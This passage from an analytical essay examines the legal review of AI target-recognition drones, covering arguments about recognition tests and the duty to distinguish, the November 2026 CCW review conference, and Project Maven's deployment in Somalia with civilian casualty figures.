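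Others hold that no test of recognition can satisfy the duty to distinguish, and Sharkey and Suchman argue along these lines. Engineers write a test's answer key in advance, but whether an attack is lawful depends partly on facts that arise later, such as who is using a building at the time and what destroying it would achieve. A perfect score therefore shows only that the machine's outputs match the answers written for earlier cases.

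Their opponents can reply that nobody expects an artillery shell to recognise civilians. The law places that duty on the people who fire it, and a drone's operators can take on the same duty. But gunners choose a target before they fire, while a drone may choose one an hour after its operator last looked at the area. The comparison with artillery is reasonable if the drone spends a few minutes searching an area that somebody has just checked, looking for objects that are military by nature, but it is poor if the drone makes a long patrol over a busy road.

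The objection is therefore right that a test can't fulfil the duty, and it seems decisive for attacks on people selected from images. But it doesn't show that every use of a tank recogniser is unlawful, because under narrow limits a commander can make the legal judgement and use the test results to decide how far to trust the recogniser.

### The review conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding agreement by 2026. Before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that both countries looked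 set to oppose negotiating binding rules.

The UN arms conference did not start negotiations on legally binding rules for autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final text. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status they left open. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to US and Russian opposition. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, responded that the delay puts civilians at risk.

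A reviewer therefore has no new international test standard, and Article 36 remains the main treaty duty. Even a future agreement might not cover the drone if a person approves each attack. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept, explains that the UN definition requires one system to select and strike a target. CSIS would instead treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as part of the weapon. On that view, a review would have to include the recogniser even if it belonged to a separate system that only advised the operator.

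### Project Maven in Somalia

Field results, unlike simulator results, concern real images, places and consequences. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an investigation of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme whose early image-recognition software searched drone footage for vehicles and people. Citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the software arrived at a base in Somalia in December 2017.

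The investigation compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, which can be used to calculate the deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

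Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

Maven may have caused some of the extra strikes, since it was meant to find more targets faster. A recogniser can make fewer errors per target and still lead to more civilian deaths if it produces many more targets. The reviewer should therefore ask how many reports the drone will generate as well as how often they will be wrong.

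Other changes could also explain the increase. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which, according to The Intercept (2019), lifted a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm noncombatants. The looser rules already applied during the last nine months of the "before" period, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate their effects from those of the software. Officers further down the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military used more contractors.

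To isolate Maven's effect, an investigator would at least need to know which strikes used it, and that information remains classified. The investigation found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. It also didn't show that Maven caused the additional deaths, and Bot Mutiny notes that The Intercept acknowledged the other factors. Palantir, which makes the current Maven system, replied that its technology helps protect civilians in war. The article contained no response from the Pentagon.

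Even the number of deaths is in dispute. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions since 2007 have killed 91 to 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. The investigation's minimum for four years alone is 104, higher than the minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so the two Airwars counts presumably include different sets of reports. Official findings can also change years later. In 2025, U.S. Africa Command reported that it had opened a new investigation into an April 2018 strike after civil society groups provided information.

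Individual cases can reveal more about the chain of links than totals do. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who lost an arm in the attack, later said that he and the two friends it killed were farm workers on their way home. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was treating the vehicle as a target, but a test of vehicle detection would have scored the case as a success because the software had correctly detected a vehicle.

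Officials have publicly linked Maven to only one set of strikes. In February 2024, a senior technology official at US Central Command said that Maven had helped identify targets in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from the strikes, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission doesn't show whether the software mislabelled an object, whether people misjudged a correct label, or whether al-Rawi was too close to a lawful target.

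To learn from such cases, an army would have to keep the image, the recogniser's report, the other intelligence, the reason for the attack and the later findings about who was there. A reviewer could then see which step had failed and change the drone's limits. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database. With fewer people looking for errors, a low number of confirmed civilian deaths would be weaker evidence that a recogniser works.
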